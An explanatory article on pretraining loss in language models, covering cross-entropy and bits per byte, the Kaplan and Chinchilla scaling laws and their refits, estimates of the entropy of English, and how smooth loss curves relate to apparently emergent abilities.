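# Pretraining loss as a measure of AI capability

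## What pretraining loss measures and why it falls smoothly

Pretraining loss is a language model's average error when it predicts the next piece of text in writing it has never seen. Developers track it throughout training because the training procedure directly lowers it. They can also forecast it for models they have not yet built, often to within a percent or two. Because it is so predictable, it has come up in arguments about takeoff, the period in which AI goes from modest to transformative capability. To say how fast a takeoff is, a forecaster has to choose something to plot against time, such as economic output or pretraining loss, and the same few years can look gradual on one plot and abrupt on another.

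### Scoring a prediction

A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are short words, fragments of longer words or punctuation marks. English tokens average about four to five characters. At each position, the model uses the tokens so far to assign a probability to every token in its vocabulary, which usually contains tens of thousands of them. Pretraining runs the model over a very large amount of text and adjusts its internal numbers, called parameters, so that it gives slightly more probability to the token that actually came next.

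Cross-entropy loss scores each prediction by the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the true token, rather than marking the prediction right or wrong. The loss is 0 if that probability is 1 and 6.9 if it is 0.001. It grows without limit as the probability approaches zero, so a model that is nearly certain of a wrong token gets a very large loss. How the model spread the rest of its probability over the other tokens doesn't affect the loss at that position.

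Suppose the text so far is "She left her keys on the" and the next three tokens are "kitchen", "floor" and a full stop.

| True next token | Probability the model gave it | Loss in nats | Loss in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| kitchen | 0.125 | 2.08 | 3 |
| floor | 0.25 | 1.39 | 2 |
| full stop | 0.5 | 0.69 | 1 |
| Average | | 1.39 | 2 |

The loss is in nats when computed with natural logarithms and in bits when computed with base-2 logarithms; one bit is 0.693 nats. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss in nats. In this example it is 4. *The Languini Kitchen* (2023) interprets perplexity as the effective vocabulary size of a uniform model. Over these three tokens, the model did as well as one that assigned equal probability to four options each time.

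The losses add because the probabilities multiply. The model gave the whole continuation a probability of 0.125 × 0.25 × 0.5, or one in 64. Since 64 is two to the sixth power, the total loss is the six bits in the last column. A compression program that used the model's probabilities would need about six bits to store the three tokens, so lowering the loss is equivalent to compressing text better.

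A model that spread its probability evenly over 50,000 tokens would have a loss of 10.8 nats per token. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud et al., 2022) reports that Chinchilla, DeepMind's 70-billion-parameter model, had a perplexity of 7.16 on a collection of Wikipedia articles, or 1.97 nats per token. Gopher, an older DeepMind model four times the size, scored 7.75, or 2.05 nats. The two models differed by only 0.08 nats, though the researchers considered them significantly different in quality.

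### Comparing one loss with another

Loss per token is hard to interpret without knowing which tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, was used. It is the total loss on a text divided by the number of tokens, and different tokenizers cut the same text into different numbers of tokens. For example, one model might have a loss of 2.0 nats per token with tokens averaging 4.2 bytes, while another has a loss of 2.2 nats per token with tokens averaging 5 bytes. The second model has a higher loss per token but a lower loss per byte, 0.63 bits against 0.69, because it makes fewer predictions over the same text.

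The conversion behind those last figures, which *Byte Language Models* (2026) sets out, is short:

bits per byte = (number of tokens ÷ number of bytes) × (loss in nats per token ÷ ln 2)

A plain English character takes one byte, so bits per byte and bits per character are the same for most English text (accented letters and other scripts take more bytes). *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them* (2026) quotes half a dozen papers from 2020 through 2026 that favour bits per byte because it does not depend on the tokenizer. *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (2024) also recommends it, along with perplexity per word and perplexity per byte, which do not depend on the tokenizer either.

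Loss per byte is an imperfect correction. Most sentences can be split into tokens in more than one way, and a model assigns some probability to splits that its tokenizer never produces. As *Training a Tokenizer for Free with Private Federated Learning* (2022) points out, that probability is lost because summing over every possible split is infeasible. Loss per byte therefore overstates a model's loss on the text itself, by an amount that can differ between tokenizers, but it is still much safer than nats per token.

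Converting units doesn't correct for differences in the text, and some text is more predictable than other text. Hoffmann and colleagues tested Chinchilla on 19 parts of the Pile, a public collection of mixed text, and its loss ranged from 0.337 bits per byte on computer code from GitHub to 1.111 on a set of mathematics problems. Code is very repetitive, so this doesn't mean that Chinchilla was three times better at code than at mathematics. Gopher's loss on the same GitHub code was 0.377, so the gap between Chinchilla's losses on code and mathematics was about twenty times the gap between the two models on code. The ranking of models can also depend on the text. Jurassic-1, a 178-billion-parameter model, had a higher loss than Chinchilla on most of the parts where both had scores, but a lower loss on the mathematics problems and on logs from a Linux chat channel.

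The test text may also not be unseen. Chinchilla was trained on about four times as much text as Gopher, and Hoffmann and colleagues cautioned that some test passages may have leaked into its training data and artificially improved its results. They therefore put more weight on other kinds of test.

### The scaling law

By the late 2010s researchers had noticed that loss falls along a power law as training runs get bigger, meaning that multiplying the size of the run by a fixed factor always multiplies the loss by a fixed factor too. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), most of them at OpenAI, made this famous in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. They trained models with 768 to 1.5 billion parameters and found that, when data was plentiful, each doubling of the parameter count multiplied the loss by about 0.95. Using ten times the compute (the number of arithmetic operations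 in training) multiplied it by about 0.89, if the compute was used efficiently. The shape of the model hardly mattered. On kinds of text absent from the training data, the loss was higher by a roughly constant amount but followed the same trend, so much of the trend carries over to other corpora even though the level of the loss does not.

Two features of the 2020 formulas limit the conclusions they can support. First, their constants depend on the tokenizer, which split 96 gigabytes of web text into 22.9 billion tokens of a little over four bytes each. Kaplan and colleagues said that these constants have no fundamental meaning. Second, the formulas set no lower limit above zero on the loss. Under a pure power law, the loss would approach zero, which would mean perfect prediction of all text. Kaplan and colleagues acknowledged that the curve had to flatten before then, although they saw no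 sign of this in their data.

Hoffmann and colleagues put the floor in. From more than 400 training runs, with models of 70 million to 16 billion parameters and between 5 and 500 billion tokens of text, they fitted the formula that most later work starts from:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

Here N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited amounts of both, so researchers can only infer it from the fit. The second term is the loss added by the model's finite size, even if it is perfectly trained. The third is the loss added by training on a finite amount of text. The fit gave E = 1.69 nats per token, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28.

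Both groups fitted smooth curves to their results, but they disagreed about how to divide extra compute between model size and data. With ten times the compute, Kaplan and colleagues advised making the model 5.5 times bigger and the dataset only 1.8 times bigger, whereas Hoffmann and colleagues advised making both a bit more than three times bigger. Chinchilla tested the second recommendation, using the same compute as Gopher with a quarter of the parameters and about four times the text, and it had a lower loss on every part of the Pile. Hoffmann and colleagues attributed part of the earlier error to using one learning-rate schedule (the plan for how large the parameter adjustments are over the course of training) for runs of every length, which made the shorter runs look worse than they needed to.

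### How steep the curve is

Training takes roughly 6 × N × D operations, so with a fixed compute budget, a larger model must be trained on less data. The loss is lowest where a × A/N^a equals b × B/D^b, because there a small shift toward either a larger model or more data no longer lowers it. As the budget C grows, the two terms must shrink in proportion to keep this balance, so N grows as C^(b/(a + b)) and the loss above the floor falls as C^(−ab/(a + b)). With a = 0.34 and b = 0.28, the exponent for the loss is about −0.154.

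Take a model that starts 0.5 nats above Hoffmann and colleagues' floor and give it more compute, always optimally split:

| Compute | Share of the loss above the floor that remains | Total loss in nats | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1× | 100% | 2.19 | 8.9 |
| 10× | 70% | 2.04 | 7.7 |
| 100× | 49% | 1.94 | 6.9 |
| 1,000× | 35% | 1.86 | 6.4 |

This is what "smooth" means for pretraining loss. Each tenfold increase in compute removes the same 30 percent of whatever is left above the floor, with no jumps and no plateaus. Because there is less left each time, the absolute gains shrink, from 0.15 nats to 0.10 to 0.07, and halving the excess takes about ninety times the compute. (The smoothness belongs to an average over very many tokens, and a model's ability at one particular task can still change abruptly.)

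The exponent is less certain than its three decimal places suggest. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) recovered 240 of the original data points by reading colours off a published chart, then refitted the same formula. They got 0.348 and 0.366 for the two exponents, along with a somewhat higher floor. The compute exponent is then about 0.178, so ten times the compute removes 34 percent of the loss above the floor. The original numbers were off because the fitting program had stopped before it converged, as a lead author on the 2022 paper later confirmed. One sign of the error was that the published fit implied a best ratio of about 70 training tokens per parameter, while the paper's other two methods supported 20, the ratio used for Chinchilla. The refit also gives about 20.

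### How far the law holds

A formula with five free constants will fit most smooth data, so a better test is to fit it on small runs and predict larger ones. *Beyond the Log-Linear Frontier* (2026) did this with the Chinchilla data, fitting curves to the runs with up to 4 billion parameters. The curves predicted the larger runs with an average error between 0.8 and 1.3 percent, depending on the formula. At a loss of 2 nats, a 1 percent error is 0.02 nats, which is small next to the 0.15 in the first step of the table above.

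In *Skaling*, Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026) found that the standard formula is accurate in the middle of a grid of training runs but off by several percent towards the corners, where a small model has a lot of data or a large one has very little. They attribute the error to adding the penalties for limited model size and limited data, which assumes that extra data helps large and small models equally. In their measurements, scaling both at once lowered the loss by more than the separate effects would suggest. Raising the sum of the penalties to a fitted power cut the average error on their own grid from 5.2 to 0.7 percent for models beyond the fitted range in both size and data. On a second group's larger grid, the error barely changed (2.5 to 2.3 percent). A 5 percent error is serious because it is about 0.1 nats, or two thirds of the reduction in loss expected from ten times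 the compute.

The most thorough recent check used very small models. Several researchers had concluded that scaling laws fitted to models with fewer than about 100 million parameters were unreliable. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) fitted the law to models of 4 million to 34 million parameters and used it to predict the loss of a 268-million-parameter model, which took about sixty times the compute of the largest model in the fit. They measured loss in bits per character to remove the effect of differences in tokenization. The prediction was accurate only after extensive tuning of hyperparameters, the settings, such as learning rate and batch size, that a developer picks before training starts. With 4 or 16 random hyperparameter combinations at each model size, the law was either not visible or could not be estimated. With 64, it was visible but imprecise.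 With 256, the fit was accurate, and its typical error on the 268-million-parameter model was about 0.004 bits per character.

Small models appear to be more sensitive to their settings. Only 7.9 percent of the random settings came within 0.1 bits per character of the best loss at 4 million parameters, compared with 28.1 percent at 134 million. The scaling law therefore describes the best loss achievable at a given model size and amount of data, and an ordinary run will usually have a somewhat higher loss. Better tuning can lower the loss as much as a bigger run does, which matters when using loss curves to judge progress.

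Lourie and colleagues also drew several independent samples of training runs and fitted the law to each. The curves agreed closely near the data but diverged further out, because each sample gave a different estimate of the floor, which makes up most of the predicted loss in distant forecasts. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) adds that uncertainty about the exponent widens a forecast in proportion to the logarithm of its distance from the fitted runs, and that a change in the training method or the data can produce a different curve altogether. The longest successful forecast among these tests comes from *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026), which replaces Hoffmann and colleagues' formula with one based on model size, batch size and the number of training updates. It predicted losses at up to 1,000 times the compute of the runs used to fit it. A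 forecast one or two factors of ten ahead, for the same recipe and the same kind of data, looks fairly safe, but longer forecasts depend increasingly on the estimate of the floor.

### Why a power law at all

There is no settled explanation for why cross-entropy falls as a power law, even after years of fitting such curves. *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* (2025) describes this as a fundamental question that remains unclear.

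*Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) proposes that the smooth fall in loss follows from two power laws. The first is that uncertainty about the next token falls as a power of the number of preceding tokens taken into account. The second is that the amount of training text a model needs to learn a dependency between tokens grows as a power of the distance between them, because distant dependencies are fainter and harder to distinguish from noise. Together, these imply that loss falls as a power law in the amount of training data. On this account, more data mostly lengthens the context a model can use, and does much less to improve the predictions it already makes from nearby words. When the losses of trained models at different context lengths were rescaled by the predicted amounts, they fell onto a single line, as the theory predicts. In this theory,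 the loss approaches but never falls below the uncertainty that would remain with unlimited context.

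## Reducible loss, irreducible loss and the entropy of text

Even a perfect predictor of text would have a loss above zero, because a writer can usually continue a sentence in more than one way. Researchers interpret the floor in a scaling law, the value that loss approaches as scale increases, as an estimate of this irreducible loss. A better model could in principle remove any loss above the floor. The accuracy of long-range forecasts depends heavily on how well researchers can estimate the floor.

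### Splitting the loss in two

Suppose writers continue "She left her keys on the kitchen" with "table" half the time, "counter" a quarter of the time and "floor" a quarter of the time. A model predicts the same three words but gives them the wrong probabilities.

| Next word | True probability | Model's probability | Model's loss in bits if this word comes next |
|---|---|---|---|
| table | 0.5 | 0.25 | 2 |
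| counter | 0.25 | 0.25 | 2 |
| floor | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 |

Over many such sentences, the model's average loss is 0.5 × 2 + 0.25 × 2 + 0.25 × 1, or 1.75 bits. A model with exactly the true probabilities would average 0.5 × 1 + 0.25 × 2 + 0.25 × 2, or 1.5 bits. Those 1.5 bits are the entropy of the next word. The other 0.25 bits are the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the extra loss a model has because its probabilities differ from the true ones.

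The split works for any probabilities. Write p(y) for the true probability of a token y and q(y) for the model's. The average loss is −Σ p(y) log q(y), and since −log q(y) equals −log p(y) + log(p(y)/q(y)), it breaks into two sums:

average loss = −Σ p(y) log p(y) + Σ p(y) log(p(y)/q(y)) = entropy + KL divergence

The entropy depends only on the writers, while the KL divergence also depends on the model. The KL divergence is never negative, because ln x is at most x − 1, so its negative, Σ p ln(q/p), is at most Σ (q − p), which is zero since both sets of probabilities add up to one. It is zero only if the model has every probability right. Over a whole corpus, both terms become averages across contexts. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) identifies the entropy term with the Bayes-optimal loss, the loss of the best possible predictor that sees the same context.

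The KL penalty can arise in two ways. A model's probabilities may be miscalibrated, so that tokens it rates at 70 percent turn up only 60 percent of the time, or the model may fail to use information in the context. A model that ignored the context and always gave each token its overall frequency would be perfectly calibrated but would still predict badly. In *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026) tested which problem matters more by fitting corrections to 45 public models, using the models' predictions but not the text. The corrections lowered the loss on fresh text by less than 0.34 percent, so almost all of the reducible loss in these models looks like missed information, though the corrections may have missed some miscalibration.

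p cannot be observed directly, because a corpus records only one continuation each time a context appears, and nearly every long context appears only once. Testing a model on more text gives a more precise estimate of the sum of the two terms but does not separate them.

### Entropy, the best reachable loss and the fitted constant

The phrase "irreducible loss" covers three quantities that can have different values.

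| Quantity | What it depends on | How anyone learns its value |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy of a text source | Who writes the text, and how much context the predictor may use | Bounds and estimates only |
| Best loss one architecture could reach on one corpus | All of the above, plus the architecture, its context window and the training method | Each training run shows that it is no higher than that run's loss |
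| The constant E in a scaling law | Which runs went into the fit, the formula and the fitting procedure | It comes out of the fit |

An architecture's best loss cannot be lower than the entropy of the text given the same context. E is an extrapolation, so it can be higher or lower than either of these.

Papers often equate the irreducible loss, E, with the entropy of text. *Active Budget Allocation for Efficient Scaling Law Estimation via Surrogate-Guided Pruning* (2026) repeats Hoffmann and colleagues' reading that E "corresponds to the entropy of natural text". *How Far Are We from Removing the Visual Encoder?* (2026) interprets E a little more carefully, as a floor set jointly by the data and by what the model has to predict.

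Unlike English, some artificial texts have an entropy that can be calculated exactly. Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026), in *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, trained small models on random walks, in which each "token" is a point on a network and the next token is one of its neighbours, picked at random. At a point with k neighbours, the entropy of the next token is ln k nats. The network had 8,192 points and 53,292 links, or about 13 neighbours per point, so the entropy is roughly 2.6 nats per step. As with natural text, the loss fell as a power law, but towards a known floor.

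The same work shows that a fitted floor can easily include more than the irreducible loss. If the amount of data stays fixed while the models grow, the loss levels off at a value that includes the extra loss from having only that much data, so each amount of data gives a different apparent floor. With Hoffmann and colleagues' constants and 100 billion training tokens, the data term alone is about 0.3 nats, so the curve would flatten near 2.0 instead of 1.69. Barkeshli and colleagues also found that leaving the floor out of the formula can make the fitted exponents less than half what they should be.

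### Guessing, betting and compressing

Claude Shannon, who founded information theory, made the first estimate of the entropy of English in 1951. He reduced English to 27 symbols (26 letters and the space), showed people a passage up to some point, and counted how many guesses they needed to get the next character right.

Those counts give an upper bound because an exact copy of the player, given only the counts, could make the same guesses and recover every character, so the text cannot contain more information than the counts do. A lower bound comes from the order of guessing. If a player always names the most likely remaining character, a character that takes i guesses had a probability of at most 1/i, since the i − 1 characters guessed before it were at least as likely. It therefore carried at least log₂ i bits. Shannon used a tighter version of this bound. With 100 characters of context,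 his lower and upper bounds were 0.6 and 1.3 bits per character, compared with 4.75 if all 27 symbols were equally likely.

The lower bound is shaky, because it assumes that people guess in the best order. Liu (2024), in *Predicting AGI by the Turing Test*, gives a simple counterexample. Take a text that alternates between two symbols and so contains no uncertainty at all, and a player who perversely names the wrong symbol first every time. Shannon's formula then gives a "lower bound" of 2 bits per symbol for a text whose entropy is zero. Shannon also took all his passages from one book. Burton and Licklider repeated the game in 1955 with more books and longer contexts, and put the redundancy of English at 60 to 80 percent, which works out at 0.95 to 1.9 bits per character. (Liu's essay has 0.7 to 1.3, apparently from using a natural logarithm.)

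Thomas Cover and Roger King replaced guessing with betting in 1978. Players divided their whole bankroll among the 27 symbols, and the stake on the right one paid back 27 times over. A player who puts a fraction b of the money on the correct character multiplies the bankroll by 27b, so the average growth per character, in bits, is log₂ 27 minus the average of −log₂ b. That last average is the cross-entropy loss, with the bets as probabilities. Faster growth therefore means a lower loss. Cover and King obtained a loss of about 1.3 bits per character. A practical weakness of the method is that players must weigh 27 possibilities at every character.

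In *Entropy of Ukrainian*, Lavreniuk, Mudryi and Chaklosh (2026) ran Shannon's guessing game in Ukrainian for the first time. Their 184 volunteers saw the first 70 characters of a sentence from a recent news article and guessed the rest. The 17,023 correctly guessed characters gave lower and upper bounds of 0.60 and 1.20 bits per character. The upper bound depends heavily on which sessions are included. They dropped the worst 65 percent, reasoning that bored players make a language look less predictable than it is. Keeping every session gives 1.83, and dropping the worst half gives 1.38. Dropping the worst 90 percent gives 0.33, which is less than half the loss of any language model on the same sentences and probably reflects lucky guesses or cheating (some players said they could find the sentences online). The best language model had a loss of about 0.72 bits per character, with capitals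 and punctuation left in. Lavreniuk and colleagues suspect that this is too low and that the models have overfitted to news writing. But the sentences were newer than the models' training data, so 0.72 is a valid upper bound, and much tighter than the one from the volunteers.

Compression programs provide further estimates. Most of the older figures here come from Liu's collection.

| Method | Bits per character | Kind of figure |
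|---|---|---|
| Shannon's guessing game, 1951 | 0.6 to 1.3 | Lower and upper bound |
| Cover and King's betting game, 1978 | 1.3 | Upper bound |
| Model that predicts a word from the two before it, 1992 | 1.75 | Upper bound |
| Compression with ever larger codebooks, 2002 | 0.7 ± 0.2 | Extrapolation |
| Best compression of a billion bytes of Wikipedia, program size included, 2024 | 0.90 | Upper bound |
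| Same file, with no limit on the program, 2023 | 0.86 | Upper bound |
| Hoffmann and colleagues' fitted floor, 2022 | about 0.54 | Extrapolation |

*Thermodynamic Measure of Intelligence* (2026) adds an estimate that uses no language model. Its method counts which character follows each stretch of text, merges stretches that have similar continuations, and gives 0.77 bits per character for English prose from Project Gutenberg, an archive of out-of-copyright books. The method strips out capitals, digits and punctuation, as Shannon's game did, so the figure is for simplified text.

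### Why most of these are upper bounds

The identity explains the pattern in the last column. Bettors, compression programs and language models are all predictors, and every predictor's loss is the entropy plus a nonnegative term. A better predictor therefore lowers the upper bound on the entropy. No predictor's loss can fall below the entropy, except by chance on a short text or because the predictor has seen the text before.

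A lower bound is much harder to get because it has to hold for every possible predictor, including those nobody has invented. Liu's example is the digits of π from the hundredth place onwards. In ordinary statistical tests they look like uniformly random digits, with an entropy of 2.3 nats each, but a short program can produce all of them, so their true entropy is zero. No general procedure can show that a text contains no hidden regularity of this kind. Entropy is also a property of a process that could have produced other texts, so a single text has no entropy in this sense until someone decides what process it came from.

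Hoffmann and colleagues got their figure of 1.69 nats per token by extending a curve past the runs they fitted it to, so it is neither an upper nor a lower bound on the entropy of text. Converting it to bits per character is also imprecise. Liu got 0.54 bits by dividing 1.69 by ln 2 and by 4.5 characters per token, but the 4.5 comes from a different tokenizer on Wikipedia text. In *Large language models and the entropy of English*, Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2026) measured the ratio for four tokenizers on nine collections of text and found values from 3.59 characters per token on poetry to 4.79 on web pages. Across that range, 1.69 nats per token converts to between 0.68 and 0.51 bits per character.

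Liu noted that most estimates are near 0.8 and called 0.54 an outlier. Results from more recent models suggest that 0.8 is too high for ordinary web text. In Ravanbakhsh and colleagues' tests on English web pages collected in August 2026, models with 9.7 billion parameters averaged 0.446 nats per byte (0.64 bits). Their central estimate of the floor on those pages is 0.317 nats per byte (0.46 bits), and they tried values from 0.260 to 0.334.

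### The missing plateau

All of these estimates assume that uncertainty about the next character settles at some value once the predictor has enough context. Shannon thought that his data levelled off at about 100 characters of context. In 1990 Wolfgang Hilberg argued that the same data fit a steady decline in proportion to one over the square root of the context length. If that decline continued for ever, the entropy per character would approach zero. Long texts would still not be fully predictable, because their total information would keep growing, though more slowly than their length. A text 100 times as long would contain only about ten times as much information. According to *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026), the modern version of Hilberg's hypothesis keeps the slow decline but lets it end at a positive value. *Repeated Sequences Reveal Gaps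 between Large Language Models and Natural Language* (2026) describes whether the final value is zero or positive as an open question.

Language models can read thousands of characters before each guess, which Shannon's players could not. Scheibner and colleagues ran four models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, over tens of thousands of long passages and recorded the average loss, which they call the code length, at each distance from the start of the passage. On general web text, the code length was still falling at about 10,000 characters, with no sign of a plateau. The results of three of the four models agreed almost perfectly beyond 1,000 characters. Results on English Wikipedia were similar. Code lengths for poetry were much longer and did seem to level off. Part of the decline came from a growing share of tokens that the models could predict with near certainty, and the rest from a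 slow fall in uncertainty about the other tokens.

A falling upper bound does not prove that the entropy itself is falling, because the models might use short contexts poorly and catch up with longer ones. Scheibner and colleagues looked for long-range structure without a model, by counting how often each pair of characters occurs at a given distance. On the web text, characters thousands of places apart still carried a small amount of information about each other, which shrank only as a weak power of the distance. This supports the idea that long contexts help, but it does not show that distant characters depend on each other directly, since everything in a text might depend on a shared topic that becomes clearer as the text goes on. *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* also cautions that the models were tested on text other than their training corpora,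 so their losses need not converge to the entropy of those corpora.

If the decline is real, each context length has its own floor. The power law for context in *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws* has measured exponents of 0.325 on simple children's stories and 0.265 on Wikipedia articles, so each tenfold increase in context closes about half of the remaining gap to the entropy with unlimited context. The evidence for this covers only a few tens of tokens. Still, a model makes many of its predictions near the start of its window, with little context, so its lowest achievable average loss depends on the window's length. A constant fitted to models with one window length is therefore not the floor for models with a longer one.

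The choice of formula matters just as much. *Scaling Laws for Code* (2025) fitted two scaling laws to the same training runs on computer code. Hoffmann and colleagues' formula gave a substantial floor, while a newer one called Farseer gave a floor very close to zero. The paper argues for a low floor on the grounds that a long enough stretch of code occurs only once in a corpus, so its recorded continuation is certain. This is weak support, because a passage that occurs once has only one recorded continuation even if its writer could have continued differently. But the two fits show that training runs of this size cannot settle whether the floor is large or negligible.

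*Limits of Reliability and Scaling* distinguishes two sources of irreducible loss, neither of which shrinks with bigger models or more training data. One is uncertainty that would disappear if the model had richer context. The other is subjective uncertainty, which would remain whatever information the model had.

### Different kinds of text

Entropy, like loss, varies with the kind of writing. Zhong, Sivan and colleagues measured it in *Semantic Chunking and the Entropy of Natural Language* (2026) by running a 70-billion-parameter model over 925 short stories from Reddit. The total loss grew by 2.56 nats for each extra token, 0.87 nats more than the floor Hoffmann and colleagues fitted to their mix of text. The increase per token was smaller for children's stories and larger for modern poetry.

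Zhong and colleagues also tried to predict these numbers from how texts are organised. They had a language model split each story into a few coherent chunks, then split each chunk again, down to single tokens. They compared the resulting trees with random ones, in which a text splits into at most K pieces at each step and every way of placing the cuts is equally likely. The entropy of such a random tree can be calculated, and it grows in proportion to the length of the text. For the Reddit stories, random trees with K = 4 matched the chunk sizes best, and their entropy is about 2.5 nats per token, close to the measured 2.56. The best K was 2 for children's stories written by AI, 3 for those written by people, and 6 for poetry, and the tree entropies tracked the measured ones in each case.

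The match is striking because Zhong and colleagues chose K from chunk sizes, not from the losses. It is hard to interpret, though. The theory leaves out word choice, grammar and facts, all of which plainly affect how predictable a text is, and the evidence for it comes from four kinds of text and from chunks that a language model drew. The differences between genres are better supported, since they appear in the measured losses without any theory. A floor for "English" is a floor for some mixture of genres, and it changes with the mixture.

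### What a small error in the floor does

Besiroglu and colleagues' 2024 refit of the Hoffmann data estimated the irreducible loss at 1.8172 nats, with a standard error of 0.03, compared with 1.6934 in the original fit. Although the difference of 0.12 nats is small relative to a typical loss of about 2, it is large relative to the reducible loss.

A model with a loss of 1.90 nats can improve by at most 0.21 nats if the floor is 1.69, as in the original fit, but by only 0.08 if it is 1.82, as in the refit. The compute needed to reduce its loss to 1.86 also depends on the exponent, which is 0.154 in the original fit and 0.178 in the refit. The other two rows move the refitted floor by one standard error in each direction and keep the refit's exponent.

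| Floor | Loss above the floor at 1.90 | Compute needed to reach 1.86 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.69 (original fit) | 0.21 | about 4 times |
| 1.79 | 0.11 | about 13 times |
| 1.82 (refit) | 0.08 | about 50 times |
| 1.85 | 0.05 | about 8,000 times |

The last row exaggerates the difference, because a fit with a higher floor would normally also have a steeper exponent, which would offset part of it. Even so, the same improvement looks routine or out of reach depending on the floor, which the data barely constrain. Besiroglu and colleagues recovered the losses from a published chart whose colour scale began at 2.00 nats, so they had little or no data within 0.18 nats of the floor they estimated. They could read the colours only to within about 0.01 nats, and they left out five runs with unusually high losses.

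Ravanbakhsh and colleagues have the same problem with much newer models, and call the uncertain floor the most important limitation of their results. For the 9.7-billion-parameter models, the reducible loss is 0.186 nats per byte with the lowest floor in their range and 0.113 with the highest. In *How Far Are We from Removing the Visual Encoder?*, the fitted exponents and the point at which one kind of model would overtake another also changed with the assumed floor.

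Researchers can say something about the reducible loss without knowing the floor. When Ravanbakhsh and colleagues combined the predictions of three 9.7-billion-parameter models that differed only in their random starting point, the loss fell from 0.446 to 0.435 nats per byte. The combined model is a predictor like any other, so the entropy must be at or below 0.435, and each single model must have had at least 0.011 nats per byte of reducible loss. This kind of evidence can show that there is room for improvement, but never that there is none. (What the last few hundredths of a nat are worth in ability is a separate matter.)

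### Is the floor a fact about language?

A sceptic can object that E has no particular connection to the entropy of language. On this view, E is the loss that one kind of model, trained in one way on one mixture of text, would approach if it were scaled up without limit. A different architecture or training method would have a different E, so a forecaster who treats 1.69 as a fact about English is mistaken.

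Matthew Barnett, one of the researchers behind the 2024 refit, faced this objection to a forecasting method he proposed in 2023, which treats the loss above E as the KL divergence between a model and human writers. He accepted the objection's description of E but replied that the distinction fades as the class of models becomes broader. One can define the entropy of a language as the limit that ever more capable predictors approach, and a scaling law also describes a limit as models and data grow. If the models are flexible enough to represent the true probabilities, the two limits should coincide. He conceded that Hoffmann and colleagues' models would probably not reach that limit, partly because they can process only a limited stretch of text at once.

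The reply is sound in principle, since the identity implies that sufficiently good predictors of one source, given the same context, converge on the same loss whatever their architecture. But it does not justify the estimate of 1.69. The refit used the same models, the same text and many of the same runs, yet the floor rose by 0.12 nats because this time the fitting program ran to completion. On the code data, a change of formula reduced the floor from a substantial value to almost nothing. Neither the language nor the training setup changed in either case, so the objection, if anything, understates the problem with E, which also depends on the curve-fitting. Barnett's method divides by the loss above the floor to estimate how much text a judge needs to tell a model from a person. For the model at 1.90 nats, raising the floor from 1.69 to 1.82 therefore multiplies that amount by about 2.6.

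## How a smooth loss curve can hide abrupt changes in ability

People usually want to know something narrower about a model than its average loss, such as whether it can add two large numbers or pass an exam. Scores on tasks like these have sometimes stayed flat while the loss fell, then risen sharply. Some jumps come from how the test is scored, while others come from real changes inside the model that affect the average loss too little to be noticeable.

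### Emergent abilities

Wei, Tay and colleagues gave the usual definition in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), which calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. On a plot of score against model size, the score stays at the level of random guessing and then climbs steeply. They argued that nobody could have predicted the climb by extending the trend from the smaller models.

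Some abilities appeared abruptly as models grew between 2020 and 2022. OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero on a set of arithmetic problems until they reached 13 billion parameters, and Google's LaMDA models needed 68 billion. On MMLU, a four-option exam covering 57 subjects, models with about 10 billion parameters or fewer did no better than guessing, while some with 70 to 280 billion did much better. Even the largest GPT-3 model failed to beat chance on Word in Context, a test of word meanings, and its developers suggested that the architecture or the training objective might be at fault. Google's PaLM, which had the same kind of architecture and 540 billion parameters, later beat chance on it. Performance that stays flat as models grow can therefore look like a permanent limitation even when a larger model would do better.

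Wei and colleagues thought that better training data could lower the scale at which an ability appears, so they did not consider that scale a fixed property of the ability. They also measured models' cross-entropy loss on the correct answers to six emergent tasks from BIG-Bench, a crowd-sourced collection of more than 200 tests. The loss was already improving in small models whose scores had not yet risen, a finding that became central to the later dispute.

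### Answers that must be wholly right

Suppose a correct answer is 20 tokens long and a test gives credit only if every token is right. If each token independently has a chance p of being right, the expected score is p to the twentieth power.

| Chance that each token is right | Loss on these tokens, in nats | Average number right out of 20 | Answers wholly right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.69 | 10 | 0.0001% |
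| 0.70 | 0.36 | 14 | 0.08% |
| 0.80 | 0.22 | 16 | 1.2% |
| 0.90 | 0.11 | 18 | 12% |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 19 | 36% |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 19.8 | 82% |

Raising the per-token accuracy from 0.90 to 0.99 increases the score from 12 to 82 percent, although the model gets only about two more tokens right per answer. The loss per answer token falls by less than a tenth of a nat. In the top half of the table, the loss falls by almost half a nat, but the score stays close to zero.

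Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that many reported jumps in ability come from how answers are scored. The chance of getting every token of an L-token answer right is roughly e^(−L × loss), so as the loss per token falls smoothly with model size, this chance stays near zero for a long time and then climbs steeply. To test this, they rescored GPT-3's answers to two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition problems by edit distance, the number of changes needed to turn an answer into the correct one. The scores then improved steadily with model size instead of jumping.

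Small tests make the change look even more abrupt. At a per-token accuracy of 0.70, only about one 20-token answer in 1,250 is entirely right, so a model will usually score zero on a 100-question test. When Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo generated more questions, every GPT-3 model they tested scored above chance.

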